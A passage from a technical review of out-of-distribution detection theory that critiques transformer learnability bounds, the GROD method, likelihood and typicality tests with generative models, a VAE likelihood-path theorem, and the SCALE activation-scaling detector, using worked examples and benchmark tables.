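The other recipe uses only two blocks, with vectors of width (K + 1) × 2τ × (2τd + 1). For two ID classes and texts of 100 tokens with 768 numbers each, the vector at each position has about 92 million numbers. The formula cannot be right in general because it doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. With one ID class, the VC dimension needed for learning grows with that number, but the VC dimension of a fixed-size network does not.

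The error appears to come from how the proof uses an approximation theorem. Jiang and Li (2023), in *Approximation Rate of the Transformer Architecture for Sequence Modeling*, show that any continuous target can be built from three continuous functions, joined by vectors of a fixed dimension. But the networks that approximate those three functions must grow as the required accuracy increases. The "if and only if" still holds, since some sufficiently large transformer exists for every finite input set, but the fixed-width construction fails.

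Zhou and colleagues also try to say how close a smaller network comes. They start from a bound by Jiang and Li on the average approximation error of a transformer with one attention head, which shrinks in proportion to

e = 1/m^(2α−1) + (m/r)^β.

Here m is the number of dimensions in which attention compares two tokens, r is the width of the feed-forward layer, and α and β depend on how regular the target is. The pairwise comparisons in the target can be written as a sum of products whose coefficients shrink at least as fast as 1/k^α. Attention reproduces the first m products, and the first term comes from the rest, whose squared coefficients add up to roughly 1/m^(2α−1).

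From this they derive a lower bound on P, which they call the probability of learnability and which is meant to be the share of the data for which detection is learnable. For n possible inputs, and leaving out constants, the bound for the highest-score detector is

P ≥ (1 − e)^((K+1)^(n+1)).

With one ID class and 10 possible inputs, the exponent is 2,048, and a guarantee of P ≥ 0.9 requires e to be about 0.00005 or less. With 100 possible inputs, e must be below about 4 × 10^−32. If e were 1/m, attention would need about 20,000 dimensions in the first case and 2 × 10^31 in the second. The bound is therefore practically zero for any existing network and any realistic set of inputs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the network must grow exponentially with n, but still conclude that large models are "guaranteed to gain superior reliability".

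The derivation is also doubtful. A bound on the average error over a continuous region limits how much of the region can have a large error, but a finite set of inputs has zero volume, so the network could be wrong on all of them. The proof then multiplies probabilities across labellings as if they were independent. Even with a valid bound on P, an engineer could not work out how many OOD items a given transformer misses, because P is neither a false-alarm rate nor a detection rate.

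### From the theorem to GROD

The theorem establishes that a good detector exists among the transformers, but not that ordinary training finds it. Zhou and colleagues tested whether it does, using points in the plane with two ID clusters and one OOD cluster. They trained transformers of many depths on the ID clusters alone. Most classified ID points accurately but put OOD points into ID classes. Networks with 60 and 400 blocks got the OOD points right, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to chance. They infer that size did not cause the other networks' failures.

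They cut off each cluster at three standard deviations to keep the clusters apart, but this does not guarantee separation. With average values for the random quantities in their formulas, the centres of the first ID cluster and the OOD cluster are about 0.7 apart, and the cut-offs are about 0.5 and 0.8 from those centres, so the clusters would overlap.

They blame the failure on the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label. When all the training items are ID, it teaches the network nothing about when to use the OOD label. GROD therefore minimises

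(1 − γ) × L₁ + γ × L₂,

with γ = 0.1. L₁ is cross-entropy over all K + 1 labels. L₂ is cross-entropy after adding up the probabilities of the K ID classes, so it depends only on the choice between ID and OOD. If a network gives two ID classes 0.5 and 0.3 and the OOD label 0.2, L₂ is −log 0.8 = 0.22 for an ID item and −log 0.2 = 1.61 for an outlier. Without outliers in the training data, L₂ is almost useless, because a network that never uses the OOD label already has an L₂ close to zero.

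GROD makes its own outliers, as feature vectors inside the network instead of as images or texts:

1. It finds ID vectors at the edge of the data. To do so, it projects them onto the directions in which the whole dataset varies most, and onto those that best separate the classes, and takes the extremes along each direction.
2. It moves a short distance outward from each extreme, away from the centre of the data or of the class, and draws random vectors around the new point.
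3. It discards vectors that are too close to an ID class in Mahalanobis distance, and then removes more at random. For ten classes and batches of 64 ID items, at most eight outliers remain per batch.
4. It gives each remaining outlier a soft label, which divides the item between "OOD" and the ID classes according to distance.

At test time, GROD passes the features and logits to VIM, an existing score that combines them. If the OOD label scores highest, GROD makes the ID probabilities equal before this step.

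### What the experiments found

For images, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned DINO, a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet without labels. For text, they used BERT, which reads a whole passage at once, and two decoder-only language models, GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. Neither GROD nor the baselines used real OOD examples in fine-tuning. One text task treats IMDB film reviews as ID and Yelp business reviews as OOD. The other, CLINC150, separates requests with known intents from those with unknown intents. The table gives AUROC, averaged over six OOD collections for each CIFAR dataset and five for ImageNet-200. GEN, VIM and ASH are scores applied after ordinary fine-tuning, and CIDER is another fine-tuning method.

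| ID data | Network | Softmax confidence | Best other baseline | GROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DINO | 0.975 | 0.988 (GEN) | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-100 | DINO | 0.879 | 0.916 (GEN) | 0.938 |
| ImageNet-200 | DINO | 0.872 | 0.912 (VIM) | 0.921 |
| IMDB | BERT | 0.743 | 0.781 (CIDER) | 0.966 |
| IMDB | GPT-2 | 0.591 | 0.750 (GEN) | 0.669 |
| IMDB | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.462 | 0.577 (ASH) | 0.670 |
| CLINC150 | BERT | 0.923 | 0.936 (VIM) | 0.958 |
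| CLINC150 | GPT-2 | 0.918 | 0.937 (VIM) | 0.952 |
| CLINC150 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.937 (ASH) | 0.936 |

GROD has the highest AUROC in seven of the nine rows, which is good but not the consistent superiority that Zhou and colleagues claim. Its average FPR95, for which lower is better under either convention, was 3.0% on CIFAR-10 against 5.4% for VIM, and 18.9% on CIFAR-100 against 24.3%. On some individual pairings, though, another method did better. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the hardest pairing for most methods, GROD had an AUROC of 0.849, against 0.869 for the fine-tuning method NPOS.

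On the film reviews, GROD nearly solved the task with BERT, but with both decoder-only models it ranked a random pair of reviews wrongly about a third of the time. Its FPR95 was 75% for GPT-2 and 83% for Llama. The fine-tuning settings differed between the models, so the architecture may not be the cause of the gap. Even so, a result on BERT is a poor guide to how the same method will perform on a decoder.

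Zhou and colleagues also removed components of the method one at a time. Detection became much worse when they set γ to zero, which removes L₂, or when they left the artificial outliers unshifted. A large γ also made detection worse, because the network then classified ID items less accurately and its clusters became less compact.

### Does the guarantee reach a language model?

The theorem covers a transformer with a classification head, the form GPT-2 and Llama took in the experiments, where they classified reviews. It does not address whether a long sequence of tokens generated by a language model is acceptable. Its definition of attention layers also lets every position draw on every other, whereas a decoder-only model lets each token draw only on itself and earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues concede that their hypothesis space leaves out some transformer families. They consider it plausible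 that newer designs such as Llama would satisfy looser conditions because they are more expressive, but they do not prove it.

The constants in the bounds depend on the unknown function that the network should compute, so nobody can estimate them to confirm that a network is large enough. Showing that a network is too small is easier. A network stored in b bits can compute at most 2^b different detectors, whereas n possible inputs allow 2^n. With one ID class, learnability requires all but one of these, so b must be at least n. Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion parameters, or 1.3 × 10^11 bits at 16 bits each, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token texts. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for Llama even on texts this short, unless the builder assumes more about the data than that ID and OOD texts differ.

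One such assumption is bounded density, which Fang and colleagues used. Zhou and colleagues note that those results carry over to transformers, even with infinitely many inputs, but still require a perfect detector for every domain.

Separation is no easier to verify. Zhou and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee it for a practical dataset, and they attribute much of the overlap in real data to the lack of a clear definition of OOD. They expect their method to work on the non-overlapping part of the data. The theorem does not establish this, though it may well be true, because the theorem assumes no overlap anywhere.

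The GROD benchmarks don't test the theorem. A handful of datasets can't confirm a claim about every non-overlapping domain, and Zhou and colleagues describe numerical validation of the theory as a big challenge. Pre-training also violates the theorem's condition that the algorithm receives only an ID sample. DINO had already trained on ImageNet, the source of the Tiny ImageNet pictures used as OOD data in the CIFAR tests. Training with artificial outliers also seems to help whether or not the theorem applies, since GROD works on ResNet50, a convolutional network the theorem doesn't cover. On that network, GROD roughly matched the best baseline on CIFAR-10 and came slightly behind on CIFAR-100, with an AUROC of 0.885 against 0.899 for NPOS.

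Zhou and colleagues list as limitations that their proofs have not been extended to specialised transformers and that there is no accepted measure of how good artificial outliers are. They add in an appendix that they have not found the best possible error rate.

Two later papers analyze the training process, which the learnability theorem ignores, but they guarantee accurate predictions under distribution shift and don't provide a rule for detecting it. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher* (2026) proves that gradient descent leads a one-layer transformer to recover a target model of a certain form, and that the trained transformer's loss stays close to the target's on shifted data. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a guarantee for transformers trained on Gaussian inputs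 and tested on a broader family of distributions. Hofmann and colleagues use attention in an out-of-distribution detector that weighs individual tokens instead of averaging them, but they support it with benchmark results, not a learnability theorem.

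## Using the likelihood of a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data so that it can produce similar items. Many generative models can also compute a likelihood for any item, without class labels. GEM gets its density by assuming that the data form Gaussian bell curves, whereas a neural network can fit much more complicated shapes. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) finds that low likelihood can fail badly as a sign that an item is out of distribution, even though it seems a natural one when the model fits the data well. The paper traces the idea to a 1994 proposal by Bishop.

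### How the models compute a likelihood

A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a code z = f(x) of the same size. Training makes the codes of the training images look like draws from a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood is

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is the log-density of the code. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches space around x. For example, if f doubles every distance on a line, it spreads the data over twice the length, so the density at x is twice the density at its code. For large images, the determinant would normally be slow to compute. Flows avoid this by leaving half of the numbers unchanged in each layer and using them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. The determinant is then the product of the scales.

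A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which turns an image into a Gaussian distribution over short codes, and a decoder, which turns a code into a distribution over images. The likelihood of an image is the decoder's density for it, averaged over all codes. Most codes contribute almost nothing, so in practice the encoder proposes K plausible codes z₁ to z_K, and the estimate is

log p(x) ≈ log[(1/K) × Σ p(x|z_k) p(z_k) / q(z_k|x)],

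where p(x|z_k) comes from the decoder, p(z_k) is the overall density of the code and q(z_k|x) is the encoder's density for it. PixelCNN, a third type of model, predicts each pixel from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts tokens.

### House numbers that look more likely than the training data

Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed likelihoods for SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean higher likelihoods. The average was 3.464 for new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 for SVHN. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits, and a typical house number had about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

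A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing also assigned a higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothing (1.833 versus 2.958 bits per dimension, where lower means more likely). PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same pattern on both pairs of datasets. A model trained on SVHN did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10, so the effect was not symmetric.

In Glow, the codes of SVHN house numbers had slightly lower densities than those of CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope, but the volume term outweighed this difference and gave SVHN higher likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a version whose volume term is the same for every image, and it still assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN. They attribute the gap in such models to the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's log-density.

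### The Gaussian shell

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions shows how a point can have a high density and still be nothing like a sample. The log-density at distance r from the origin is a constant minus r²/2, so the origin is the densest point. But the volume available at distance r grows in proportion to r^3071, and the probability of finding a sample at that distance is proportional to

r^3071 × exp(−r²/2).

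If the in-distribution (ID) data follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the density of their distance r from the origin peaks at r = √3071, or about 55.4, and nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58. A typical sample has a log-density about 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm) below that of the origin. A detector that flags low densities would therefore rank the origin as the least suspicious point, though almost no samples fall near it. It would also rate data with the same centre and half the spread as less suspicious than the ID data, because they lie near radius 27.7 and have log-densities about 1,152 nats higher.

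Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that something similar happens in image models. Their CIFAR-10 model never generated house numbers, despite the high density it gave them. They proposed flagging likelihoods that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Their test takes a batch of M items and computes

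|average of −log p(x) over the batch − H|,

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. It flags the batch if the result exceeds a threshold, which they set by drawing many batches from held-out ID data.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and every batch of ten, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. This is much better than flagging low likelihoods, but the test assumes that all the images in a batch come from the same source, and a detector has less information when it must judge a single image.

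The test also reduces each batch to one number, so it has simple counterexamples. Suppose the Gaussian describes 3,072 independent pixel values, with the origin as a plain grey image. Brightening every pixel by one standard deviation gives another plain grey image, exactly √3,072 from the origin. This image passes the test perfectly, although every sample from the Gaussian looks like random noise. A batch can also pass because its errors cancel, as when one point is at the origin and another is at radius 78.4.

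Failures of this kind occurred with real images. When Glow was trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, CIFAR images had almost the same distribution of likelihoods as new faces, and the test statistic was even lower for the OOD images than for the ID ones. When PixelCNN was trained on images of clothing, the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 notMNIST images, which show letters. Nalisnick and colleagues show that, with large enough batches, the test detects any OOD distribution except one whose typical set lies inside the model's, but nobody can rule out that exception for unseen data.

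### Densities depend on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the trouble would remain even if the model had learned the ID density exactly. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how one measures volume. If an invertible function f re-describes the data, the density becomes

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

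If a factory makes cubes with side lengths s between 1 and 3 cm and probability density s/4, the density is 0.25 for the smallest cubes and 0.75 for the largest. If the factory records volumes instead, the density is (s/4)/(3s²) = 1/(12s), which is 0.083 for the smallest cubes and 0.028 for the largest. A detector that flags the 5% of cubes with the lowest probability density would reject small cubes in the first case and large ones in the second, even though the cubes are the same and both densities are exactly right.

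Typicality tests have the same weakness. Le Lan and Dinh replace each coordinate with its percentile given the preceding coordinates. This turns any strictly positive density on a convex region into a uniform one, so every point passes the typicality test with a perfect score. They also show how to construct coordinates in which the densities follow any chosen ranking, including the reverse of the original. The Gaussian shell also depends on coordinates. If we describe each point by its direction and its distance r from the origin, the density gains a factor of r^3071 and falls to zero towards the origin, which was the densest point before.

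Le Lan and Dinh argue from the principle that, with unlimited data and an unlimited model, a detector's output should not change when the data are re-described by any continuous invertible map. This is demanding because, in two or more dimensions, such a map can move any interior point of a uniform distribution to the position of any other while keeping the distribution uniform. A detector that depends only on the ID distribution and satisfies the principle must therefore treat all interior points alike. An engineer could reasonably reject the principle on the grounds that pixel values are a good description of images. But that is an assumption about which images count as unusual, and Le Lan and Dinh want such assumptions stated openly.

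The likelihood ratio does not have this problem, because the factor |det ∂f/∂x| appears in both densities and cancels. Comparisons between two language models also use such ratios. Morteza and Li's ideal detector thresholds the ID density, which is equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test against OOD data that are uniform in the chosen coordinates. Choosing whether to record sides or volumes therefore amounts to choosing an OOD distribution.

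The coordinate problem does not affect language models, because renaming the tokens does not change the probability of a text. Their likelihoods can still be misleading for other reasons, as perplexity was for the BBC-trained summariser.

### Is the model wrong, or the method?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the high likelihoods of OOD images to estimation error. They also argue that no method can work without assumptions about the OOD data. This is because any detector with a 5% false-alarm rate will miss every OOD item if the OOD data consist of the ID items it doesn't flag.

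Two earlier papers also give reasons to doubt the models. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives an example in which a model of the wrong form puts its peak where the data are rare. For instance, a single Gaussian fitted to two narrow clusters at −1 and 1 has its highest density at 0, where there are no data. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) points out that many different models fit the same training data, so the likelihoods from any one of them are unreliable away from those data.

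The error need not be large. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model assigns zero density to house numbers and an average of 3.464 bits per dimension to CIFAR-10 images. If we mix in the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on SVHN, which averages 2.057 bits per dimension on house numbers, with a weight of one in a trillion, that weight adds 40 bits per image, or 0.013 bits per dimension. House numbers then average about 2.07 bits per dimension. The fit to CIFAR-10 is practically unchanged, and the mixture generates a house number about once in a trillion samples.

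But the same calculation also applies to a perfect model. If one in a trillion images from the source of CIFAR-10 really were a house number, the true density would also be higher for house numbers. We cannot distinguish this case from the previous one using the 50,000 training images.

The two arguments are compatible because they start from different premises. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the ID density is positive everywhere. If house numbers instead have zero density under the ID distribution, no change of coordinates can make that density positive. A perfect model could then flag them all without a false alarm, and the observed failure would have to come from estimation error. If ID and OOD data overlap, even a perfect model cannot separate them without error.

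There is some evidence that estimation error matters in practice. The faces and CIFAR images that had nearly matching likelihoods under Glow were easier to tell apart under PixelCNN and a VAE. The true densities were the same in all three cases, so the difference must come from the models. This is a reason to improve the models, but better models wouldn't guarantee detection, since Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even when the supports are disjoint.

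### A conditional guarantee for variational autoencoders

In *Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood*, Huang, He and Lui (2024) look for a guarantee that doesn't need an accurate density. They observe that a VAE's likelihood combines how well the decoder reconstructs an image with how ordinary its code is, so a very good reconstruction can hide a strange code. Their likelihood path principle is to separate the quantities that go into the likelihood. For a VAE, these are the means and spreads that the encoder and decoder produce.

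The theorem uses two conditions on the networks:

- The decoder is L-Lipschitz if moving a code by a distance t moves the output by at most L × t. Similar codes then give similar images.
- The encoder is co-Lipschitz with constants K and k if images whose codes fit in a ball of diameter t are never more than K × t + k apart. Very different images then cannot have nearly the same code.

It also requires all but a fraction ε_ID of ID images to be at least a distance m from all but a fraction ε_OOD of OOD images. For example, Gaussians centred at −6 and 6 with a variance of 1 overlap everywhere, but ignoring 0.3% of each leaves a gap of 6. Finally, the reconstruction error on ID images must never exceed r, with m > 2r.

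If the encoder condition holds, or the decoder condition holds with L ≤ K, the theorem states that at least one of two things is true of a random ID image and a random OOD image, with probability at least 1 − ε_ID − ε_OOD:

- their codes differ by at least (m − k)/K, in both mean and spread;
- the reconstruction error on the OOD image is at least (1 − L/2K) × m − r + kL/2K.

For example, let m = 10, r = 1 and L = 2, and suppose that the codes of an ID image and an OOD image are less than 3 apart. Their reconstructions are then less than 6 apart. The ID reconstruction is within 1 of the ID image, so the OOD reconstruction is less than 7 from the ID image. The OOD image is at least 10 from the ID image, so its reconstruction error must be more than 3. The detector can therefore catch the OOD image by its poor reconstruction if its code is close to an ID code, or by its unusual code if not.

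The published proof has two gaps. It shows only that the codes differ in mean and spread taken together, not that they differ in each separately. For encoders that violate the co-Lipschitz condition, it also derives the second bound from a single pair of images that violates the condition, then applies that bound to random pairs. The argument in the numerical example works for every separated pair, and it repairs the theorem if we halve the first bound and apply that bound to the combined code.

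Even the repaired theorem does not provide a detection rate at a given false-alarm rate. ID images can have codes far from one another, so a large distance between two codes does not necessarily indicate an OOD image. The reconstruction bound can also be too weak to use. With m = 10, r = 4, L = K and k = 0, it guarantees only that OOD images have an error of at least 1, while ID images can have errors of up to 4.

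### From the theorem to a working detector

Computing distances to the codes of many ID images would be slow, so Huang and colleagues use a shortcut. They observed that ID codes lie near a spherical shell, and they measure only the length of the code's mean, the length of its spread, and the reconstruction error. A standard outlier detector combines the three numbers. They claim a guarantee for the shortcut too, but a code can lie on the shell and still be far from every ID code. The brightened grey image passed the typicality test because of the same weakness.

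The results are nevertheless good on the pair of datasets that started the debate. The table gives AUROCs for the single-VAE version of the method with the outlier detector COPOD, using CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The last column gives the better available result from two diffusion-based detectors from 2023. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step.

| OOD data | VAE likelihood | Likelihood path | Diffusion |
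|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, mirrored left to right | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, upside down | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.63 |

A small VAE thus matched much larger diffusion models, but all the methods were close to chance on mirrored images and not much better on CIFAR-100. Huang and colleagues attribute the results on mirrored images to a small separation m. Few users would want a detector to flag mirrored images, but the weak results on CIFAR-100 matter more because it contains different kinds of objects. The same group's workshop paper, *Inference, Fast and Slow* (Huang, He and Lui, 2024), also presents the approach as a way to detect OOD inputs when the likelihood itself is unreliable.

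They did not show that their trained networks meet the theorem's conditions, and they acknowledge that the constants are difficult to check and that it is unclear how to enforce them. Multiplying together the largest stretch factor of each decoder layer gives a valid upper limit on L, but this limit can be too large to be useful. For example, ten layers that each stretch distances by at most 3 give a limit of 59,049. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no two CIFAR-sized images are more than about 55 apart, so the minimum difference between codes that the argument could guarantee would be less than 0.001.

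The encoder is harder still. A continuous encoder that compresses 3,072 pixel values into a few hundred numbers must give some different images the same code, so k cannot be zero for all images. The theorem needs the condition only between ID and OOD images, but an engineer can't test it there without knowing the OOD data. The separation m has the same problem as the distance τ in the results of Garov and Chaudhuri. An engineer can readily measure only the reconstruction error on ID images, which Huang and colleagues found to be small. But the theorem requires a limit on this error for every ID image, which a test sample cannot establish.

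The theorem applies to VAEs, and Huang and colleagues leave extending it to flows and diffusion models for future work. Le Lan and Dinh's argument already covers diffusion models used as density estimators, because it doesn't depend on how a model computes its density.

### A guarantee for compressing an encoder

Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025), in *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, prove a different guarantee for VAE encoders. They start with a large "teacher" encoder whose code is disentangled, meaning that particular numbers in it respond to particular features of a scene, such as brightness. An unusual value therefore shows which feature of the input is abnormal. A self-driving car could use this to decide whether to return control to a human driver.

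A smaller "student" encoder learns to imitate the teacher under two constraints. When brightness changes, the student's brightness numbers must contain the same information about the change as the teacher's, and its other numbers must contain none of it. The guarantee uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. If this complexity is low, the average loss on the training sample must be close to the expected loss on new data from the same distribution.

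The guarantee therefore concerns how well the student preserves the teacher's disentanglement and does not bound the share of OOD images that either encoder detects. It also assumes that the teacher is at least partly disentangled. The evidence for the student's OOD performance comes instead from Rahiminasab and colleagues' experiments, which use a Jetson Nano, a small computer for embedded systems, and images from the CARLA driving simulator.

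## Scaling a network's activations

Most classifiers in use have no generative model of their inputs, so a detector has to use numbers that the classifier already computes. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SCALE, which requires no retraining. It multiplies an image's activations by a factor computed from those activations, then scores the resulting logits. The paper also gives a mathematical analysis of why the factor tends to be larger for ID images. The analysis depends on a condition that involves the OOD data, so it is not an unconditional guarantee.

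### The energy score

SCALE's last step is the energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed for OOD detection in 2020:

energy = T × log[exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)].

Here z₁ to z_K are the logits and T is a constant, usually 1. A low score suggests that the input is out of distribution. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy is only slightly above that logit.

Softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits, whereas energy also depends on their overall level. The logits (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give a softmax confidence of 0.88, but their energies are 2.13 and 12.13.

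### How SCALE works

SCALE processes each input in four steps:

1. It takes the activations in the network's last hidden layer. ResNet-50, the convolutional network in the main experiments, has 2,048 of them.
2. It divides the sum of all the activations by the sum of those above a chosen percentile. The result is r.
3. It multiplies every activation by e^r.
4. It computes the logits from the enlarged activations, then their energy score.

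The table gives two made-up vectors of ten activations, with the top two as the upper group.

| Activations | Total | Top two | r | e^r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out: (3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 14 | 6 | 2.33 | 10.3 |
| Concentrated: (4, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 8 | 7 | 1.14 | 3.1 |

If the largest logit is 5 for both vectors, scaling raises it to 51.6 for the spread-out vector and 15.7 for the concentrated one (ignoring the constant terms, or biases, in the last layer). The concentrated vector therefore looks much more likely to be OOD. This is usually correct for ResNet-50, because OOD images tend to produce very high activations in a few units.

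*Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) proves that the largest logit's share of the energy score grows with the scaling factor. On ResNet-50, that share, averaged over OOD images, rose from 92.3% to 99.9%. SCALE's score is therefore practically e^r times the largest logit.

Scaling a network's activations can change the predicted class when the logits include biases, although Xu and colleagues claim that it cannot. Suppose the activations contribute 1 and 0 to two logits whose biases are 0 and 2. The logits are (1, 2), and scaling the activations by 10.3 changes them to (10.3, 2), so the prediction switches from the second class to the first. In practice, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 76.18%, and an engineer can always take the label from the unscaled network.

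### Results on ImageNet

Xu and colleagues tested SCALE on ResNet-50 with the top 15% of activations as the upper group. Its AUROC averaged 0.814 on two collections of images that resemble ImageNet's and 0.965 on three less similar ones, compared with 0.759 and 0.895 for the energy score alone. At a 5% false-alarm rate, SCALE missed 9.5% of the plant photographs from iNaturalist but 68% of the images in SSB-hard, a collection chosen to be difficult. Xu and colleagues picked the percentile using a validation set of OOD images, so the method depends on some assumptions about what OOD inputs will look like.

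Their training method, ISH (Intermediate Tensor Shaping), fine-tunes a trained network for ten more epochs. It multiplies the activations by e^r when computing the update to the last layer's weights, but leaves the network's outputs as they are during training. Images with a large r, which Xu and colleagues regard as the most typical of the ID data, therefore have more influence on the update. With SCALE as the detector, ISH raised the AUROC to 0.840 on the similar collections and 0.968 on the others. Part of this gain came from the extra training, since ten ordinary epochs gave 0.827 and 0.962.

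### The rectified-Gaussian analysis

ResNet-50 rectifies its last hidden layer, so no activation is negative. Xu and colleagues model each activation as max(0, g), where g is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. All ID activations share one pair of values for μ and σ, and all OOD activations share another. The analysis assumes that

μ_ID/σ_ID > μ_OOD/σ_OOD.

They conclude that, for some range of percentiles, the upper group contains a smaller share of the total for ID data than for OOD data, which makes r larger for ID data.

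We can check this with the model's expected sums. Let γ = μ/σ, let φ and Φ be the density and cumulative probability of a standard Gaussian, and let C(p) be the average of the top 1 − p share of that Gaussian. As long as the cut-off for the upper group is above zero,

r ≈ [γΦ(γ) + φ(γ)] / [(1 − p) × (γ + C(p))].

With p = 0.85, C(p) is 1.55. If γ is 0.5 for ID data and 0 for OOD data, r is about 2.26 for ID data and 1.71 for OOD data, so SCALE multiplies ID activations by 9.6 and OOD activations by 5.5.

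The published proof relies on approximations that fail for values like these. It drops φ(γ) on the grounds that σ is small, but only the ratio μ/σ matters, and at γ = 0.5 the dropped term is half of the numerator. It also treats C(p)/γ as small, although it is 3.1 here. The conclusion still holds, because differentiating the formula shows that r increases with γ at every percentile whose cut-off is above zero.

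SCALE's AUROC falls when the percentile goes above about 85. C(p) keeps increasing over this range, from 1.55 at the 85th percentile to 2.06 at the 95th, which contradicts Xu and colleagues' suggestion that the drop in AUROC is connected with a fall in C(p). Their other suggestion, that r becomes unreliable when it depends on few activations, is more plausible.

The analysis also covers an older method, ASH, which scales the upper group by e^r and sets everything else to zero. This pruning removes 57% (8/14) of the spread-out vector's total but only 12.5% (1/8) of the concentrated one's. Because the spread-out vector looks more like ID data, pruning narrows the gap that scaling widens. In the ImageNet tests, pruning alone lowered the AUROC steadily as the percentile rose, while scaling alone raised it up to the 85th percentile.

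### Why the analysis is not a guarantee

The condition compares the ID data with OOD data that the builder has not seen. Once someone has measured μ/σ on iNaturalist, the condition can explain why SCALE worked there, but it can't show that SCALE will work on the next dataset.

Even when the condition holds, the result describes a typical value of r and does not bound the detection rate. The model predicts almost perfect detection in the numerical example. With 2,048 independent activations, r would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 across OOD images, far less than the gap between 1.71 and 2.26. Real detectors make many more errors because images within each dataset differ in ways the model leaves out.

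The score also depends on the largest logit, which the comparison of r leaves out. If an OOD image had the concentrated vector's r of 1.14 and a largest logit of 20, its logit after scaling would be about 63, higher than the spread-out vector's 51.6. SCALE would then rank the OOD image as less suspicious than the image with the spread-out vector.

The Gaussian assumption is weakly supported too. Xu and colleagues ran chi-square tests and treated average p-values above 0.05 as verification. If the activations were Gaussian, the p-values would average about 0.5, but the reported averages run from 0.08 for iNaturalist to 0.30 for ImageNet.

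SCALE and its successors do not strictly guarantee coverage. Kim and colleagues warn that this is true of every OOD detection method, but some classifiers have bounds that hold for every input in a stated set.

### Benchmarks where the condition fails

*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) measured μ/σ in the four main set-ups of OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. All four use convolutional networks with rectified activations, so the analysis should apply. The condition failed in three, where r tended to be larger for OOD data at most percentiles.

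SCALE still had a higher AUROC than plain energy in three of the four set-ups, so it must have helped in at least two where the condition fails. In the fourth, CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it lowered the AUROC from 0.900 to 0.852. Guglielmo and Masana used SCALE's best percentile in each set-up, which may account for some of its success. Either way, the condition is a poor guide to whether SCALE will improve detection.

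The network seems to matter as much as the data. The strongest activations were higher for OOD images than for ID images on ImageNet with ResNet-50, but lower in the three set-ups with ResNet-18. Xu and colleagues had also found that SCALE outperformed energy on CIFAR-10 (AUROC of 0.973 against 0.946), using a different network, DenseNet-101, and a partly different set of OOD datasets.

### What negative activations do to r

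If no activation is negative, the upper group's sum can't exceed the total, so r is at least 1. But many newer networks don't rectify their last hidden layer. Of the ten high-accuracy ImageNet models that Guglielmo and Masana list, only two rectify theirs.

Suppose the two zeros in the spread-out vector become −5. The total falls from 14 to 4 while the top two still add up to 6, so r drops from 2.33 to 0.67. This is below the concentrated vector's 1.14, so SCALE now enlarges the wrong input's activations more. If the two zeros become −8 instead, r is −0.33 and SCALE shrinks the activations.

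Transformers make this cancellation especially likely because they often use layer normalization, which subtracts a vector's average from each of its entries. The entries then add up to zero, so with no further steps r would be 0 and e^r would be 1 for every input. Networks then rescale and shift the entries by learned amounts, so the total is rarely exactly zero. But it is still a small remainder left after large positive and negative numbers cancel, and it is a poor measure of how concentrated the activations are.

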